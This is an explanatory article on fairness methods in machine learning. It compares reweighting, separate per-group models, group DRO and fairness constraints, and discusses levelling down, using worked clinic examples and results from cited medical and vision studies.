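Reweighting may reduce a group's error more than choosing a subset of the data, because choosing a subset changes only which examples the model learns from. In the clinic example with 100 measurements from group A and 1,000 from group B, training on all the data gives A an error of 0.0340. Training on the best subset gives 0.0094, a reduction (Δ) of about 0.025. Keeping all of B's data at a lower weight gives 0.0080, a reduction of about 0.026.

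The construction works only if the developer knows who belongs to the group when the model is in use. A hospital usually knows a patient's age, but the developer of a content filter may have to guess which group a comment concerns. Using the construction can also be illegal. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, warn that some jurisdictions forbid treating members of protected groups differently in certain decisions, such as hiring.

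Overlapping groups weaken the guarantee. For example, a second model trained for comments about Muslims also handles comments about Muslim women, and it could do worse on those while doing better on comments about Muslims overall. Each harmed group also needs its own model and search for the best subset, so Rolf and colleagues consider the approach practical only for a small number of groups.

The proof also assumes that the best subset is known. For a small group, a subset may look best only by chance, and the developer might then give the group a second model with no benefit.

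### Training each group's model on its own data

The simplest separate models, which Dwork and colleagues call decoupled classifiers, are each trained only on their own group's data. Dwork and colleagues define the "cost of coupling" as the largest possible gap between the overall loss of the best single model and that of the best set of separate models. For linear classifiers, it is at least 0.25, even if the single model receives group membership as an input. For example, a high value of some feature may mean a positive label in the majority and a negative label in the minority. A linear model can add a different constant for each group, but it has the same slope for both, so it can't beat random guessing in both groups at once.

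Separate models also give up any help from other groups' data. Dwork and colleagues tested linear regression on more than 40 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature to define two groups. On a number of datasets, models trained on one group's data alone did clearly worse than a single model that received group membership. The researchers therefore kept the outside examples but gave them less weight. For group A, training minimizes

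n_A·L_A + θ·n_B·L_B,

where L_A and L_B are the average training losses in the two groups. Setting θ to 0 gives a separate model and setting it to 1 gives ordinary pooled training. With θ chosen for each group by cross-validation, the method improved performance on many datasets and reduced it on far fewer.

Training separate models without sharing data between groups can produce uneven results. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) used medical records to compare separate logistic regression models with a pooled one that ignored group membership. They defined the groups by age and sex, or by age and HIV status in the last dataset. The table shows the change in error rate on test patients, in percentage points; negative numbers are improvements.

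| Dataset | Patients | Everyone | Group with the best result | Group with the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 181 | −2.6 | −10.6 | +8.4 |
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | −7.0 | −21.7 | +7.8 |
| Cardiac patients (eICU) | 1,341 | +0.9 | −13.0 | +8.6 |
| Cardiac patients (MIMIC) | 5,289 | −2.2 | −7.9 | 0.0 |
| Deaths in hospital (MIMIC) | 25,366 | −3.2 | −20.8 | +0.6 |
| Intensive-care risk score | 7,797 | −0.4 | −3.5 | +23.3 |

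Separate models did little or no harm in two of the three larger datasets. In the third, shown in the last row, one group's error rose by 23.3 points while the overall error fell slightly. That dataset probably has few HIV-positive patients, so a separate model for them would have had very little training data. The figures in the first row mean little because the test set is a fifth of 181 patients, or about nine per group.

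The largest comparison on hospital records is less favourable to separate models. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from three databases, one with 212,140 patients. Separate models by age, sex or ethnicity generally performed no better than a pooled model, though they were better calibrated in some cases, such as when predicting deaths among patients under 45.

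This doesn't show that all of the outside data helped. As the clinic example showed, pooling everything can work better than using no outside data but worse than using some of it. Pfohl and colleagues compared separate models with several ways of training on everyone's data, so they would have missed any benefit from leaving some of it out.

### Shared models with group-specific parts

A compromise is to share most of a model and let a few parameters differ between groups. Separate intercepts removed the harm in Rolf and colleagues' single-line simulation, where the two groups had the same true slope. If the added parameters don't match how the groups differ, they can make a group worse off.

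Suriyakumar and colleagues give an invented example with 101 people. All 25 young men and 25 old women are sick, and all 24 young women and 27 old men are healthy. A model that doesn't use age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. A linear model with one adjustment for age and another for sex makes 24 mistakes, but all of them are on young women, whom the first model classified correctly. The linear model makes these mistakes because it has no adjustment for being both young and female.

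In the sleep apnea data, adding age and sex to a shared model similarly lowered the overall training error, from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. There were 49 men under 30, so their increase amounts to one or two people. In four of the six datasets, at least one group would have had significantly fewer errors with the pooled model or with another group's predictions.

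### Checking that no group loses

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions for using separate models. Each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model, which they call rationality. It must also be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model, which they call envy-freeness. If both hold, members of a group who want accurate predictions have no reason to hide or misreport which group they belong to.

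Their method starts with a pooled model and repeatedly splits it by an attribute such as age or sex. It tests every intermediate set of models on held-out people and rejects any that significantly violates either condition. It then picks the remaining set with the lowest error for the worst-served group, so some groups may share a model. On five datasets with four to 12 groups each, the main version of the method produced no significant violations on test data, while separate logistic regressions for every group produced five in total.

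For small groups, finding no significant violation is weak evidence that the conditions hold. The method assumes they hold unless the data show otherwise, and a test on a few dozen people would miss all but large losses. Ustun and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of examples from each group that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the smallest advantage of the group's own model over the alternatives in training. If that advantage is halved, the group needs four times as many examples.

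Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, giving each group whichever of three models works best for it: the pooled model, a shared model that includes group attributes, or a separate model. They tested this on predicting deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. For Black women, the shared model was wrong more than half the time, and a separate model cut the error rate by over 30 percentage points. They seem to have chosen the best model using the same test patients on whom they report the gains, which probably makes the gains look too large.

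### Finding the right weight

The clinic example shows why a single set of weights can't suit both groups. Suppose the clinic estimates a group's average by giving weight *w* to the average of B's measurements and 1 − *w* to the average of A's. The expected squared error for A is

w²(D² + s²/n_B) + (1 − w)²s²/n_A,

which is lowest when

w = (s²/n_A)/(s²/n_A + s²/n_B + D²).

With 100 measurements from A, 1,000 from B, D = 0.2 and s = 1, the best weight for A is about 0.2. Swapping the groups in the formula gives the best weight for B.

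| Estimate | Weight on B's average | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 0.91 | 0.0340 | 0.0012 |
| Best single estimate for A | 0.20 | 0.0080 | 0.0324 |
| Best single estimate for B | 0.98 | 0.0394 | 0.0010 |
| Lowest possible worst error | 0.50 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Each group's own data only | 0 for A, 1 for B | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

The estimate with the lowest error for A gives B about 26 times the error that pooling does. If the clinic reports a separate estimate for each group, each with its own weights, the error is 0.0080 for A and 0.0010 for B, both lower than with pooling.

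With the best weight, B's data never raise A's expected error, however many measurements B contributes. But at that weight, B's 1,000 measurements help only as much as about 24 extra measurements from A would, and even an unlimited number would help only as much as s²/D², or 25.

In practice, the clinic has to estimate D. The estimated gap between the groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily come out anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The formula would give a weight of 0.91 for a gap of 0 and 0.06 for a gap of 0.4. Any weight below about 0.39 gives A a lower error than ignoring B, so choosing a low weight is fairly safe.

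The same idea works for models with many parameters. A developer can give each group its own parameters and add a penalty for the distance between them. Increasing the penalty moves the groups from nearly separate models to nearly identical ones. In the clinic example, pulling A's estimate towards B's average with the right penalty reproduces the weight of 0.2 exactly.

### Importance weighting and group DRO

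The two most common reweighting methods choose weights for other reasons. Importance weighting makes the training set match the population the model will serve. Each example from group *g* gets the weight

γ_g/α_g,

where γ_g is the group's share of the population and α_g is its share of the training set. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 2% of the training set, each of its examples counts five times. If the training set already matches the population, every weight is 1 and the method changes nothing, even if one group's data are harming another.

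Large weights also make training depend heavily on a few examples. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, but one supplies only 100 of 1,000 training examples. If losses have the same variance within each group, the weighted estimate of the population's loss has 2.8 times the variance it would have with 500 examples from each. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues prove a more general version. Unless the weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of each group's losses, some other mix of data and weights gives the same expected value with less variance. Reweighting is therefore less effective than collecting the right mix of data.

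Group DRO aims to minimize the highest group loss:

minimize over models the maximum over groups of L_g,

where L_g is group *g*'s average training loss. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, this is the same as preparing for the worst possible mix of groups when the model is in use, because the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

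At each training step, the algorithm multiplies every group's weight by e^(η·L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η sets the speed of adjustment. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model on the weighted loss. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to about 0.40 and 0.60.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) notes that group DRO needs a strong penalty on large parameters to avoid overfitting small groups. Nearly all the weight can also end up on one group when the weights adjust quickly and there is little data. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the group weights back towards equality. In its dataset, one group, women with a certain lung cancer, had five training examples.

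Group DRO prioritizes the group with the highest loss, even if an externality did not cause that loss. A group whose outcomes are naturally hard to predict could get most of the weight, while a group harmed by another group's data gets no help because its loss is second highest. Even when the method protects the right group, it can greatly increase the error for others. In the clinic example, minimizing the worst group's error gives both groups an error of 0.0128. Compared with pooling, this is much lower for A but about ten times higher for B, and both groups would have lower error with an estimate from their own data.

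### When did reweighting help?

In their reallocation experiments for *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training on five datasets.

| Dataset | Groups | Importance weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Animals and vehicles | Less effective than group DRO | Lowered group losses |
| Skin lesions | Patients under 55 and others | Less effective than group DRO | Lowered group losses |
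| Online courses | Two levels of education | Little effect | Not tested |
| Census incomes | Women and men | Little effect | Not tested |
| Book reviews | History and fantasy | Raised the loss | Not tested |

Both methods helped most when one group supplied very few of the training examples. In some of those cases, group DRO lowered the loss for the whole population as well as for the worst-served group. The advantage shrank when the training set was close to the best mix of groups, and Rolf and colleagues conclude that the methods help partly by making up for a poor mix. Some of the advantage may also come from the extra tuning these methods received.

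The experiment also provides little evidence about harm from outside data. With the total number of examples fixed, a rare group had a high loss partly because it had few examples of its own. Reweighting can make those examples count for more without adding information to them.

Reweighting may also have little effect on a very large network. If a network can fit every training example almost perfectly, all the losses end up close to zero whatever their weights. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes earlier work in which giving a minority more weight failed in such networks but discarding some of the majority's examples worked. It also cites a later study that found the two approaches about equally good on common benchmarks.

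### Levelling down

Many fairness methods aim only to close the gap between groups. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it "levelling down" when a method closes this gap by making the better-off group, or every group, worse off.

They illustrate it with an imaginary system that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The hospital can first relabel some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A gap may remain when further false alarms become unacceptable. The hospital could close it by relabelling borderline white patients as low risk, but it would then miss more cancers in white patients and catch no more in Black patients.

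A fairness constraint can automatically lower the share of cancers a model finds in one group. A rule requiring the model to find the same share in both groups doesn't specify what that share should be. Changing the model's least confident predictions reduces overall accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to satisfy the rule is usually to raise one group's detection rate and lower the other's.

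Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn and census data, equalizing the share of each group's high earners that the model found reduced that share for men. With AI Fairness 360 and German credit data, reweighting improved results for women and worsened them for men. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for computer vision reduced the average share of positive cases found in every group.

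Ustun and colleagues give an invented example in which requiring equal accuracy leaves both groups with more errors than necessary. The two groups have nearly opposite patterns, and the pooled model is wrong for 33% of group A and 67% of group B. The constraint removes this gap by giving both groups an error rate of 50%, but separate models would give both 33%.

Dwork and colleagues show exactly when an emphasis on equality starts to reward harm. Suppose training minimizes

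(1 − λ)(L₁ + L₂) + λ|L₁ − L₂|,

where λ sets the importance of closing the gap. This equals

2λ·max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − 2λ)(L₁ + L₂).

If λ is above ½, the second term is negative, so raising the better-off group's loss can improve the score by lowering it. Suppose the two groups have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and nothing can reduce the 0.3. With λ = 0.75, raising the first group's loss to 0.3 lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.15. With λ = 0.25, the same change raises the score from 0.35 to 0.45.

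At λ = ½, the score is the higher of the two groups' losses, which is what group DRO minimizes. Raising the better-off group's loss then leaves the score unchanged until that loss exceeds the other group's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least a certain share of cancers, instead of equality between groups. A hospital can often meet this standard by lowering the cut-off for flagging patients in the worst-served group. This causes more false alarms, and it can't fix a model that ranks a group's patients badly.

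### How do the methods compare now?

Recent comparisons mostly find that fairness methods bring modest gains, if any, over carefully tuned ordinary training. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested more than ten methods, including separate classifiers, resampling and group DRO, on seven image datasets. They first tuned ordinary training thoroughly, since a weak baseline can make any other method look good. Many of the methods did not reliably beat this baseline. The most consistent improvement came from data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images and needs no group labels.

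Tan, Hu and Zhang count a method as harmless if no group's risk is higher than under ordinary pooled training. This test detects levelling down but can miss a data externality, because pooled training may already harm a group. In the clinic, a method that lowered A's error from 0.0340 to 0.0300 without affecting B would pass, even though training on A's data alone gives an error of 0.0100. To detect such harm, a developer would also have to compare the method with a model trained on less outside data.

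Group DRO has had mixed results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it improved average group accuracy on most datasets, though usually by less than two newer methods and by less than expected. Most of its training sets had only 800 images. Pfohl and colleagues found that group DRO generally didn't improve on pooled training for hospital records. When they defined groups by age, it often made predictions worse for younger patients.

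Some methods reduce gaps between groups but noticeably lower performance. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) compared ways to reduce differences between age groups on chest X-rays. Giving more weight to examples that a first model got wrong, a common method, lowered the AUROC by about 0.028 on one collection and 0.036 on another. Another method, which discourages the network from encoding age, narrowed the gap at first but lost nearly all of that benefit as the link between age and disease in the training data grew stronger.

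*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) compared reweighting with a constraint on error rates. Reweighting reduced performance less, while the constraint reduced bias slightly more. The improvements were modest, and the constraint reduced differences between the sexes by a median of 16.5%.

Nearly all of these methods need group labels, at least during training. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a method that aims to avoid harming any group without access to attributes such as sex or ethnicity. This would help where collecting those attributes is illegal or impractical, but a developer would still need them to check the results for a particular group.

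### Matching the remedy to the cause

These comparisons apply the same methods to many datasets, regardless of what causes the gaps. A remedy aimed at a known cause is more likely to work, and some of the most useful of these remedies aren't fairness methods.

| Cause of the harm | Remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The groups share a pattern but start from different baselines | A separate intercept for each group | The developer must know each person's group |
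| The groups follow different patterns | Separate models, or separate weights on outside data for each group | Small groups have too little data to fit a model or choose the weights |
| One group's data are noisier | Less weight on the noisier examples | The developer must estimate the noise |
| Base rates differ | Group-specific intercepts or cut-offs | Estimates are unreliable for small groups, and the law may forbid them |
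| A feature reveals the source, and the source predicts the label | Equal shares of positive cases from each source | Discards data, and the link may remain among similar images |
| Features are on different scales | The same units throughout, or a larger penalty on coefficients | A change of units can't fix other differences between the features |
| The model has too little capacity | A larger model | Some groups may stay worse off after the average recovers |
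| The groups give opposite labels to the same input | Information about the user, or a separate model for each group | Someone must choose whose answer counts if everyone has to get the same one |
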